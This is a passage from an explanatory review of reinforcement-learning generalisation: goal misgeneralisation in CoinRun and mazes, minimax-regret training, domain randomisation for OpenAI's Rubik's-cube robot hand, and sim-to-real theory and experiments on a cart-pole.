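Shah and colleagues also tried moving the coin a shorter distance in more of the levels. They placed it 80%, 90% or 100% of the way through the level, equally often, so about two levels in three had a coin slightly short of the end. Agents trained this way also collected coins placed anywhere else in the level. The 2% experiment had moved the coin to very different places, but only in a few levels. Both methods worked, which suggests that an agent can stop relying on a feature without seeing every value of it in training.

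A little variety helped less in the maze with the cheese. The team placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. As the region grew, agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Varying the right feature only a little may therefore not be enough.

### Why training can pass over rare levels

Rare levels contribute little to the average reward that training maximises. Suppose that 2% of CoinRun's training levels have a moved coin, and that an agent which ignores the coin hits it by accident on 55.5% of those levels and succeeds on all the others. Then

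loss on moved-coin levels = 1 − 0.555 = 44.5%

loss in average training reward = 0.02 × 0.445 ≈ 0.9%

This loss is smaller than the 1.9% of levels on which Cobbe and colleagues' best-trained agent failed for ordinary reasons. If only one level in a thousand has a moved coin, the loss falls to 0.04%. An agent therefore gains little on average by learning about the coin, and that gain shrinks quickly as levels with a moved coin become rarer. Training may still respond to such levels, since moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to correct most of the error in Langosco and colleagues' experiment.

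Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to stop averaging. Regret on a level θ is the reward that the best possible policy would earn there minus the reward that the current policy π earns:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. The coin-ignoring agent has no regret on ordinary levels and an average regret of 0.445 on levels with a moved coin. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst mixture of levels for it. In practice a second program, called the adversary, keeps choosing levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can go on serving moved coins, however rare they were in the original supply.

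Two theorems compare this with ordinary training. A level is distinguishing if a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can do badly there by the intended goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use. Let C be the reward that such a policy can lose on each distinguishing level, with total reward scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let ε be how far short of the optimum training may stop.

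According to the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, a policy can be within ordinary training's tolerance, ε, yet pursue the proxy after deployment and fall short of the best possible reward there by more than βC. The proof resembles the coin calculation. A proxy-following policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

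By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum earns within ε of the best possible reward in use, whatever the mixture of levels. This follows because, if the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and so has zero regret. A policy within ε of that one has regret of at most ε on any mixture. With ε at 0.02, ordinary training could accept the coin-ignoring agent, whose average loss is 0.009, but minimax-regret training could not, because the adversary can find a mixture on which the agent's regret is at least 0.445.

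The guarantee weakens when the agent sees only part of the level, since some regret may then be unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that learning can stagnate if the adversary chooses only levels on which the agent cannot improve.

### Testing minimax regret in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze games where they could set α exactly. They tried values of α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, as well as 0 and 1. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In their version of Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

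Agents trained with plain domain randomisation learned the proxy goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents that saw one distinguishing level in a thousand gradually stopped misgeneralising after more than 200 million steps. When these levels were rarer, agents still did worse than those trained with most of the regret-based methods, even after 1.5 billion steps.

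One of the regret-based methods, PLR, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When given the exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

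Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score on each level. In Keys and Chests, the team's program compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for every level, which is feasible only in a toy game. The practical alternative is to estimate regret as the highest score the agent has achieved on the level minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomisation in Keys and Chests.

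The estimate reveals the error only if the agent sometimes succeeds by luck. If an agent sometimes bumps into a moved coin, its best score on that level is well above its average, and the difference shows that something is wrong. In Keys and Chests, an agent that favors keys rarely scores well by chance on a level with only three chests. Its best score stays low, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary skips the levels the agent most needs. ACCEL made this worse by filling its store with edited copies of the wrong levels.

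Choosing the levels with the lowest reward doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried this in Cheese in the Corner, the adversary filled around 80% of its store with mazes where walls blocked the mouse from the cheese, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Such mazes have zero regret because no policy could get a higher reward in them.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, offer a better estimate of regret. In their mazes, a locked door occasionally blocks the only path, and the agent must first fetch a key. Existing estimates favour levels the agent already solves often, so they miss these rare ones. The new estimate compares the agent's result on a level with the best result implied by its own value predictions along the way. It produced better agents than the older estimates,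 and combining it with a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores helped most in large mazes. But these mazes test skill, and the method may not carry over to agents that have learned the wrong goal. To keep out impossible mazes, it scores any level the agent has never solved as zero. That rule would also exclude a level on which an agent that ignores the coin always misses it.

### Who makes the informative levels

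The CoinRun training levels were not varied enough, and the 2% experiment supports this explanation of the agent's error. But adding variety is less useful as general advice, because the researchers knew what to vary only after they had thought of the error.

Regret-based training frees the designer from naming the proxy or saying how often the coin should move, but something still has to produce levels that separate the goals. In the main maze experiments, none of the regret-based methods could correct the agent when α was zero, because the adversary had no distinguishing levels to find and its edits could not create any. ACCEL worked even at zero once the researchers wrote an edit that moved the cheese. The second theorem has the same limit, since its guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate. It also assumes that the reward is correct on the strangest of those levels.

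Armstrong and colleagues tried replacing the reward with a single human choice. Their agent saw 50 levels with moved coins but was never told whether it had succeeded. The program compared these levels with the training levels and derived two candidate goals from the differences, and a person chose between them by comparing two pictures. After further practice on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of moved coins, against 59.13% for the standard agent. The method also needs levels in which the coin has moved. It is proprietary, and the results come from its developers' own test.

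Sometimes an agent learns the wrong goal because its training episodes are too short, however varied the levels are. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields are useful only while monsters remain. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, but varying the map alone would not have addressed the cause. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating every relevant kind of variety as a core difficulty, since any training set leaves many features of the world fixed. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants, when the user really wanted to meet friends in whatever way suited them.

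Adding the right levels late may also work less well than including them from the start. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents that had learned to fetch one object and then trained on another still favoured features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value it more and learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Moving right works on most CoinRun levels even after some coins have moved, so an agent that already relies on it may be slow to learn about the coin.

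## A robot hand trained only in simulation

The game agents ran only in the program they were trained in, but a robot trained in simulation has to work with a real body in a real room. Engineers use domain randomisation to prepare it for the move.

### Random colours and a real table

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used domain randomisation to teach neural networks to find an object on a table from a single camera image. They trained the networks only on rendered images, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning because the simulator could supply each object's correct position.

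For every image, their program changed the lights, shifted the camera's position and angle slightly, and added up to ten other objects as distractors. It also gave each surface a random texture, which could be a plain colour, a gradient or a checked pattern. The images looked nothing like a real room. The team hypothesised that, with enough variation, a network could treat a real photograph as one more variation.

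On 480 webcam images of eight simple shapes, the networks' position estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. This sim-to-real gap of about a centimetre was small enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. Training without distractors raised the average error on real tables with other objects from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, but hardly changed the error for an object on its own. Keeping the camera still raised the error for a lone object from 1.3 cm to 2.0 cm, and leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. Each kind of variation therefore mainly prevented errors caused by that same kind of variation. Textures needed the most variety. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if the images shared fewer than 1,000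 sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000.

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea of randomising simulations to a 1997 proposal by Jakobi, who advised completely randomising the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the parts that do. Tobin and colleagues did much the same when they randomised textures without limit but kept the camera within a few centimetres of its real position. Other researchers soon randomised physics too. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a 2018 policy that was trained with random mass, friction, damping and delay, and then used a real robot to push objects without further training.

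### Letting the ranges grow

Someone still has to choose how far each setting should vary. If the range is too narrow, it may not include the real robot's value. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) explain in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* that too wide a range makes the policy overcautious, because it has to work under conditions that no real robot will meet. In 2018, OpenAI's robotics team trained a robot hand to turn a block, using ranges that had taken months to tune manually.

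For their next project, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice. They used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a humanoid hand with 20 powered joints. Their method, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), works as follows:

1. Start with a single environment, with every setting at a value calibrated to the real robot. Each range has zero width.
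2. In about half of the episodes, pick one setting at random, such as the size of the cube, and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw all the other settings at random from their own ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches before the episode ends.
4. After 240 results for that end of the range, take the average. If it is 20 goals or more, move the end outwards by one small step. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone. Then clear the results and start counting again.
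5. In the other half of the episodes, draw every setting at random from its range.

The policy learns from both kinds of episode. The steps are small. For example, one step changes the size of the largest simulated cube by about 0.3%. By the end of training, the simulated cube ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide and from 36 to 158 grams in weight, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

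To measure how much variety a policy had trained on, the team used the entropy of the distribution:

H = (1/d) × Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

Here d is the number of settings, and φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the lower and upper ends of the range for setting i. H is the average logarithm of the ranges' widths, so doubling every width adds log 2, or about 0.69, to H.

The simulator also lacked some physical effects. The team manually added a few, including motor delays and slack in the gears. To stand in for the rest, they used small neural networks, with new random weights each episode, to alter the hand's actions and push on the cube. In simulated tests, these random networks worked better than an adversary trained to make the policy fail. The team attributed this to diversity, since a trained adversary is stronger but disturbs the hand in fewer ways.

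The policy also needed a memory. It received the positions of the fingertips and the cube, but not the cube's weight or how slippery it was. Without a memory, it would have to respond the same way to a heavy cube and a light one in the same position. The network therefore included a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information from one step to the next, letting the policy respond to how the cube had moved so far. The team expected that, with too many environments to memorise, the policy would learn a general way of adjusting to whichever one it was in.

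### Turning a block in simulation and on the robot

Akkaya and colleagues first compared policies on the block from the 2018 project. The hand must turn the block to one target orientation after another until it drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 targets. The table gives the average number of targets reached, over 500 trials in simulation and ten on the robot.

| Policy | Entropy of training ranges | Training | Simulation | Robot |
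|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | −0.348 at most | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR Small | −0.881 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR Medium | −0.135 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR Large | 0.126 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR XL | 0.305 | Longer, more compute | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR XXL | 0.393 | Longer, more compute | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The manual policy and ADR Large are the only pair that differed solely in their training environments. They had the same network, training time and computing power. ADR Large's ranges, calculated with the entropy formula, were typically at least 1.6 times as wide. It did slightly worse in simulation but reached about five times as many targets on the robot, so choosing between them by simulated score would have meant picking the worse policy for the robot.

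The manual policy was trained on the hand-tuned ranges, and the simulated test used the same ranges. The policy's score of 42.5 is therefore F, its performance on fresh instances of what it had practised, and F − U is almost 40 targets out of 50. More practice within those ranges could have raised F by at most 7.5 targets.

The rest of the table is harder to interpret. ADR Small, Medium and Large are snapshots of a single training run, so the later ones had both wider ranges and more practice. XL and XXL also had more computing power. The increase from 16.0 to 32.0 therefore cannot be attributed to variety alone.

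Ten trials per policy is also very few. ADR XXL reached all 50 targets in four trials and more than 40 in two others, but dropped the block or got stuck after 5 to 13 targets in the remaining four. The standard errors are 1.1 for the manual policy and 3.6 for ADR Large, so the difference between these two policies is probably real. The difference between ADR Large and ADR XL could easily be due to chance.

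These scores depend heavily on the state of the hardware. The 2018 policy averaged 18.8 targets when it was first tested, but 4.0 when the team ran it again in 2019, after modifying the hand and the rest of the set-up. The new manual policy used ranges from the same 2018 project, which nobody had retuned for the modified hand. The matched comparison therefore shows that ADR did much better than outdated ranges. In 2018, the policy trained with freshly tuned ranges did about as well as ADR Large, though on different hardware and after months of work.

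ADR also starts with narrow ranges and widens them as training goes on. To see whether this order mattered, the researchers trained new policies from scratch with fixed ranges copied from the ADR runs. The wider the fixed ranges, the more slowly the policies learned, and ADR reached high scores sooner than any of them. The researchers ran this test only in simulation. Like the easy levels in Procgen, the narrow early ranges probably let the policy find some reward before the task got hard.

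### A vision network without randomisation

The policy relied on a separate network to estimate the cube's position and orientation from three camera views. Akkaya and colleagues trained this network on rendered images, with and without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
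|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 6.52° | 7.81° | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm |
| Not randomised | 3.95° | 128.83° | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |

Without randomisation, the network judged orientation better in simulation, but its orientation estimates on real images were no better than random guesses, which are off by about 126° on average. Its position error on real images was larger than the cube itself. This is the clearest effect of variety in the whole project. A network trained on only one style of picture can rely on exact colours and shading that no real camera reproduces.

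Once the images had some variety, adding more made less difference. Training a network with ADR for about the same time reduced the real-world orientation error from 7.81° to 7.48°.

### Solving the cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to handle than a block because its faces can jam if they are slightly out of line. Ordinary software worked out which moves to make. The hand had to carry them out by turning the top face and flipping the cube to bring other faces to the top.

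Every trial used the same sequence of 43 steps, with 26 face turns and 17 flips. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. In most tests, Akkaya and colleagues used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face, while cameras tracked the cube's position. In the last test, the cameras measured both, helped by a notch cut in each centre sticker.

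| Policy | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, about two weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about two weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR XL, months | Sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR XXL, months | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR XXL, months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each policy had ten trials, so 20% means that the hand finished twice. In a third trial it completed 42 steps, one short of the full scramble. With cameras alone, the same policy completed fewer than half as many steps on average, so some of the failures came from misjudging the cube rather than from poor finger control.

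The two policies trained for two weeks can be compared directly, and neither finished even half of the scramble. Success came only after months of training, during which the team also improved the simulator, adjusted the training settings and changed the network. Wider ranges of simulated conditions were therefore only one of several causes.

A more accurate simulator improved performance substantially by itself. The original simulation misrepresented how the last two joints of each finger move together in the real hand. After the researchers corrected this and recalibrated the joints, the average number of turns over ten trials on a simplified cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3.

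Practice for the cube added up to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. OpenAI ran 64 graphics chips and 920 other machines for several months to produce it.

### Adjusting to the cube during use

The team believed the policy transferred well because it learned about its surroundings as it went along. They tested this in simulation, over 10,000 trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. The policy was much more likely to fail on the early flips. The average times included only trials that reached all 50 flips, so they can't have fallen just because trials in the hardest environments ended early.

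Part of the early delay arose because the cube started in a random position and the hand first had to get a good hold. To separate this from the effect of missing information, Akkaya and colleagues wiped the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips, when the hand already held the cube well. The next flip took longer, and the times then came down again. This increase was smaller than the delay at the start, so both a poor grip and missing information caused the early slowness.

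In another test, the researchers left the policy's memory alone and suddenly changed the physics. The policy slowed down again, and this time it also became more likely to drop the cube, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old conditions. In a third test, they disabled a random joint. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never did as well as with an intact hand. It also did worse than in trials where the joint had been broken from the start, possibly because it had already settled on a way of moving.

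The researchers then checked whether the policy's memory held this information by training a small network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of an episode, but more than 80% were correct after a few seconds. Accuracy for the mass of the Rubik's cube was only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass has little effect when the hand turns the cube slowly. For the block policies, accuracy on size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for ADR Small to 83% for ADR XL. This fits the idea that a policy with more varied training learns more about each environment, although ADR XL had also trained for much longer.

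The evidence from the real robot is anecdotal. The team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. None of these conditions had been part of training, but the hand could still turn and flip the cube several times under each one. The team didn't measure how much worse it performed.

### Robot hands in 2025 and 2026

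Training in simulation takes far less computing time than it did in 2019. According to He and Xu, running both the physics and the learning on a single graphics chip made training 100 to 1,000 times faster than simulating on ordinary processors. *DexSim2Real* (2026) still uses hand-set ranges and ADR as baselines, but trains each method for only 48 GPU-hours. OpenAI trained for several months on 64 chips, or well over 100,000 GPU-hours. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and modern chips are faster. *DexSim2Real* also reports 50 real-world trials for each task, repeated with three random seeds, while OpenAI ran ten trials.

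Researchers have found other ways to set the ranges. Tiboni and colleagues point out that ADR can only draw settings evenly from a range, and that it spends half of its training at the ends. Their method looks for the most varied distribution that the policy can still handle:

maximise H(ν) subject to G(π, ν) ≥ α

Here ν is the distribution of settings, H is its entropy, G is the share of episodes in which policy π succeeds, and α is the lowest share the designer will accept. To predict how a wider distribution would affect G, the program gives more weight to past training episodes whose settings would be common under that distribution, so it needs no separate tests at the boundaries. A robot arm trained this way pushed a real box without being given the box's weight or centre of mass. Language models can also choose the ranges. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei,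 2026) reports that one such system, DrEureka, matched ranges designed by people for tasks with robot hands.

Grasping transfers best from simulation to reality. A 2025 system called RobustDexGrasp succeeded with 97.0% of nearly 248,000 simulated objects and 94.6% of 512 real ones, a drop of 2.4 points, though the two sets of objects were different. Two-handed robots trained in simulation can also twist the lids off bottles they haven't handled before. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that a five-fingered hand could grasp and manipulate objects with controlled force without further training outside the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) describes a similar approach for humanoid robots that work from camera images.

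A policy doesn't always need to practise on many shapes. Pei describes an earlier system, HORA, that trained only on simulated cylinders and then rotated dozens of different real objects. It had no camera or touch sensors and inferred what it was holding from the recent movements of its own joints. As with OpenAI's hand, adjusting during use seems to have partly made up for the limited variety in training.

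Turning a cube within the hand is still difficult for some systems. The policies in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) did much worse on a real LEAP Hand, a low-cost research model, than in simulation, despite domain randomisation and careful measurement of the hardware. The best policy, trained only on a simulated LEAP Hand, averaged 2.0 over ten trials, each lasting until the cube fell. One trained on several kinds of hand did worse, apparently because it had learned only movements that were safe for all of them. Tiboni and colleagues warn about this overcaution, and here the extra variety was irrelevant to the robot in use.

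Touch transfers worst from simulation to the real world. A policy that grasped by touch alone succeeded in only 27% of real attempts across 20 objects, even after its developers calibrated the simulator against real sensors. Pei considers simulated touch for robot hands generally weak, although simple signals can be enough. Another system rotated objects without seeing them, using sensors that detected only whether each part of the hand was touching something.

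It is hard to know how well these results would hold up in another laboratory. He and Xu graded the main claims of 185 papers on robot learning and found no independent replication of any of them. This gap in the evidence is serious because OpenAI's policy lost most of its skill after changes to the hand it had been developed for.

In September 2026 a robot hand solved scrambled cubes far more reliably than OpenAI's had, but it had learned from human demonstrations rather than in simulation. For *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a motion-capture glove to guide a real hand through 576 turns of a 2×2×2 cube. They trained the policy's actions on the 435 best turns, about half an hour of movement. The policy then failed in three of 300 turns, whereas a simpler policy trained on the same demonstrations had failed in 61. The full system solved all ten scrambled cubes in an average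 of 137 seconds. The team removed nearly all of the simpler policy's errors by changing how the network represents the cube and training it to predict what would happen next, without adding any variety to the demonstrations of successful turns.

The two projects set different tasks. The 2×2×2 cube had fewer pieces than OpenAI's full-sized cube, and it carried printed markers so that cameras could track it. The learned policy turned only two of its layers, while the thumb and middle finger held the cube still. When the hand needed a different grip, a separate planning program had it put the cube down on the table and pick it up again. OpenAI's policy had to flip the full-sized cube between the hand's fingers without dropping it.

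## Why a randomised simulator can still fail on a real robot

Domain randomisation is most likely to work when the real robot behaves like one of the simulated robots the policy practised on. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out how much reward a policy can lose when this condition holds. Real robots often don't meet the condition, because the simulator leaves out a physical effect that no setting of friction or weight can imitate.

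### The simulator as a set of possible worlds

Chen and colleagues treat a simulator as a set of possible worlds that share the same goal and actions but differ in their physics, such as friction or wind speed. At the start of each training episode, the program draws one world at random and keeps it until the end, but the policy's input does not identify which world it is. The researchers assume that the real world, M*, is in the set, although nobody knows which one it is.

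They define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

Gap(π) = max V(π′, M*) − V(π, M*)

where V is expected total reward. This is regret, as in the maze experiments, but measured in the real world. It differs from F − U, which compares a policy's real score with its own simulated score. A timid policy that scores 50 in simulation and 50 in reality has an F − U of zero, but if the best policy for the real robot scores 100, its gap is 50.

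Chen and colleagues suppose that training succeeds completely. It finds the policy with the highest average reward over the whole set, and this policy can remember the episode so far. An episode has H steps worth at most one point each, so no policy can lose more than H. The gap then depends on the set of worlds:

| Simulated worlds | How the gap can grow with H |
|---|---|
| Finitely many, each pair clearly different in some situation | log³ H |
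| Finitely many, some of them nearly alike | about √H |
| Infinitely many, with a fair share close to the real one | about √H |
| Infinitely many, with almost none close to the real one | H |
| Any set in which mistakes can take unlimited time to undo | H |

If the gap is of order H, the policy may lose a fixed share of the reward however long the episode lasts. If it is of order √H, the policy loses only ten times as much reward in an episode 100 times as long, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. A gap of order log³ H is smaller still for long enough episodes. Chen and colleagues also prove that no training method can improve on √H in general, because for any policy there is some set of worlds in which it loses at least that much.

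The upper bounds come from comparing the trained policy with a simple one that experiments first and then acts on what it finds. Suppose this simple policy loses at most C in each of M worlds. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. But the whole of that loss, added up over the M worlds, could fall on a single world, and that world could be the real one. Hence

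Gap(π) ≤ M × C

The factor M is a drawback of variety, because each extra world gives the real one less weight in the average. Minimax-regret training would avoid this factor by limiting the loss to at most C in every world, but it is hard to do when nobody knows the best possible score.

The bounds are too loose to certify a particular robot, so the theory is more useful for showing which conditions matter. The full bound in the second row of the table is of order D√(M³H log(MH)), where D is an upper limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any situation to any other. With 100 worlds (M), a D of 10 and a leading constant of 1, the bound drops below the episode length H only when episodes last well over 100 million steps.

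### A control that may be reversed

A small example shows why the policy needs a memory and why the set of simulated worlds has to include the real one. A robot must move left or right as instructed, but its controls are reversed in half of the simulated worlds. The robot can see which way it moved, and it earns one point for each correct step in a 100-step episode.

A policy without memory responds in the same way at every step, whatever happened before. If it is always right in one world, it is always wrong in the other, so its expected score over 100 steps is 50 points. A policy with memory guesses on the first step, observes the result and is right from then on. Its expected score is 0.5 + 99 = 99.5 points, half a point below the maximum. In a 1,000-step episode, it would still lose only half a point on average, while the policy without memory would lose 500.

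Now suppose that the real control has a fault that reverses it at every step, which happens in none of the training worlds. A policy that tests the control once and trusts the result is right on roughly every second step and scores 49.5 points on average. A policy that checks the control after every step and assumes it will work the same way next time is wrong at every step after the first and scores half a point on average. Both policies score 99.5 in training, so the training scores can't be used to predict either failure or to choose between the policies.

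Adding worlds with the alternating fault to the training set would fix this. A policy with memory would then need only two steps, instead of one, to identify which kind of control it had, and its expected score would be 99 points in every world. But a designer can add the fault only after thinking of it, as with the moved coin in CoinRun.

Memory doesn't help if the first mistake can't be undone, such as one that breaks the robot. Even the policy with memory then loses everything half the time, so its expected loss is half of H however long the episode is. The bounds therefore require that the robot can always get from any situation to any other in a limited time, which isn't true of a robot that can break by falling down the stairs.

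### A laboratory cart-pole

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained policies in simulation for a real cart-pole. One policy swings the hanging pole up, and another takes over near the top and keeps it balanced.

Their simulator was much more detailed than Gym's cart-pole. It had 13 physical constants, including the masses of the cart and pole, the damping at the hinge, and the resistance, gearing and inertia of the motor. The policy chose a voltage between −10 and 10 every hundredth of a second, instead of applying a fixed push.

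The balancing policy trained with all of these constants fixed and worked on the real machine. It recovered when the researchers tapped the pole up to about 14 degrees from vertical. An accurate model was enough for this task, in which the pole and cart barely move.

The first swing-up policy was also trained with fixed constants. It succeeded in simulation, but on the real machine it broke a plastic wheel in about two seconds. In the recording, the voltage went from −6.5 to 9.1 in 0.02 seconds. The simulated motor could switch direction this fast without any problem, but the real cart slipped. When Xu and Tran added a little noise to the simulation, the same violent switching appeared there.

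They then put a filter between the policy and the motor, both in training and on the machine:

new voltage = old voltage + (0.01 / 0.3) × (requested voltage − old voltage)

At each step, the voltage moves only a thirtieth of the way towards the policy's output. Even if the output jumps from −10 to 10, the voltage changes by only 0.67 volts in one step, compared with about 8 volts per step when the wheel broke.

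With the filter in place, Xu and Tran trained policies with different amounts of randomisation. In each randomised case below, the ranges started at zero and widened over the first 100 or 500 episodes. The middle column gives the number of runs in which the pole got close to upright under the heaviest simulated noise.

| Constants varied in training | Simulated runs | Real machine |
|---|---|---|
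| None | 82 and 83 of 100 (two policies) | Failed |
| Three motor constants, by up to 5% | 100 of 100 | Worked |
| The same three and hinge damping, by up to 10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| All physical constants, by up to 10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |

In simulation without noise, all of these policies brought the pole near the top in every run, usually in about two seconds. On the real machine, the one successful policy typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pole up and balanced, though it could start again if someone knocked the pole down. One of the policies trained by varying every constant left the pole swinging for 200 seconds.

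Reward in simulation was a poor guide to which policy would work. The policy with the highest average reward in these tests never got the pole near the top, even in simulation. It had trained with four constants varied by the full 10% from the start.

Xu and Tran suggest that the wider ranges were unrealistic for a machine that always runs in the same laboratory. The policy received only the current position, angle and speeds, and this lack of memory may also have contributed. The theory's guarantees don't cover policies without memory. Xu and Tran also note that the known bounds assume a finite number of possible actions, whereas a voltage can take any value in its range.

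The experiment doesn't show what caused the success, because the successful policy differed from the next one in the number of constants varied, the width of the ranges and the speed at which they widened. The researchers couldn't train a matching policy without the gradual widening because the successful policy's training program had fixed settings. They describe their hardware tests as a limited campaign.

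### What simulators get wrong

Randomisation can cover errors in a simulator's numbers. If the real cart weighs 5% more than the simulated one, varying the simulated weight by 10% will include the real weight. But if the simulator leaves out a mechanism, no choice of numbers will make it match the robot. For example, if it doesn't model wheels breaking, varying the motor constants won't add that failure.

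Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, catalogue errors of both kinds. These are some of the main ones:

| Source | Common simplification | Real robot | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Rigid parts and simple contact | Parts bend, and surfaces stick and slip | Objects slide out of the grip |
| Sensing | Random noise of constant size | Noise depends on light, motion and surfaces, and persists between readings | A policy used to simple noise fails |
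| Actuation | Motors deliver the requested force at once | Motors lag, gears have slack, and firmware filters the commands | Jerky or unstable movement |
| Delay | Messages arrive immediately | Messages arrive late or get lost, and may trigger a safety stop | The robot freezes or slows down |

Some of these errors change while the robot is working. A battery's voltage falls when several joints accelerate at once, so the motors are weakest when they need to produce the most torque. Parts also warm up and wear out. Domain randomisation usually draws each value once and holds it for the whole episode, so even a wide range may not prepare a policy for a value that drifts or, in the extreme case, for the control that reverses at every step.

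Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse, because it searches for whatever earns reward, including behaviour that works only because of a flaw in the simulator. The fast switching that broke the cart's wheel was close to optimal in the simulation, where switching was harmless.

Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator can be wrong about many things without affecting F − U, as long as the policy doesn't depend on them. Designers can therefore choose inputs and movements for the policy that don't rely on what the simulator models badly. For example, depth measurements are easier to simulate than colour photographs, and slow movements depend less on exact forces and delays than fast ones.

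Aljalbout and colleagues also recommend checking whether simulated scores predict real ones across a group of policies. If the correlation is close to 1, researchers can choose between policies in simulation. If it is near zero, a higher simulated score is no reason to expect better performance on the robot, even if most of the policies work there.

For legged robots, modelling the motors accurately has mattered more than randomising over wider ranges. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomising the physics was not enough. Its developers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. A year later, another team replaced the motor equations in its simulator with a neural network. The resulting policies worked on a real four-legged robot without further training, and the robot could get up after a fall.

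Cloth is harder to simulate because it can take so many shapes and its stiffness isn't visible. He and Xu describe a 2018 experiment in which a policy trained with randomised images and physics succeeded in about 90% of real attempts at the easiest task, but only about 40% when folding a cloth diagonally and 47% when hanging one up. They found that projects in this area gained most from transferring something other than a complete policy, such as a single flinging movement, and least from adding more randomisation.

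### Measuring the robot or widening the range

Engineers who don't know a robot's exact weight or friction can measure it or train over a range of possible values. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares the two approaches on a pendulum that a motor must swing up. A second simulator with hidden settings stood in for the real robot. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, but the starting guess was 1.0 for both.

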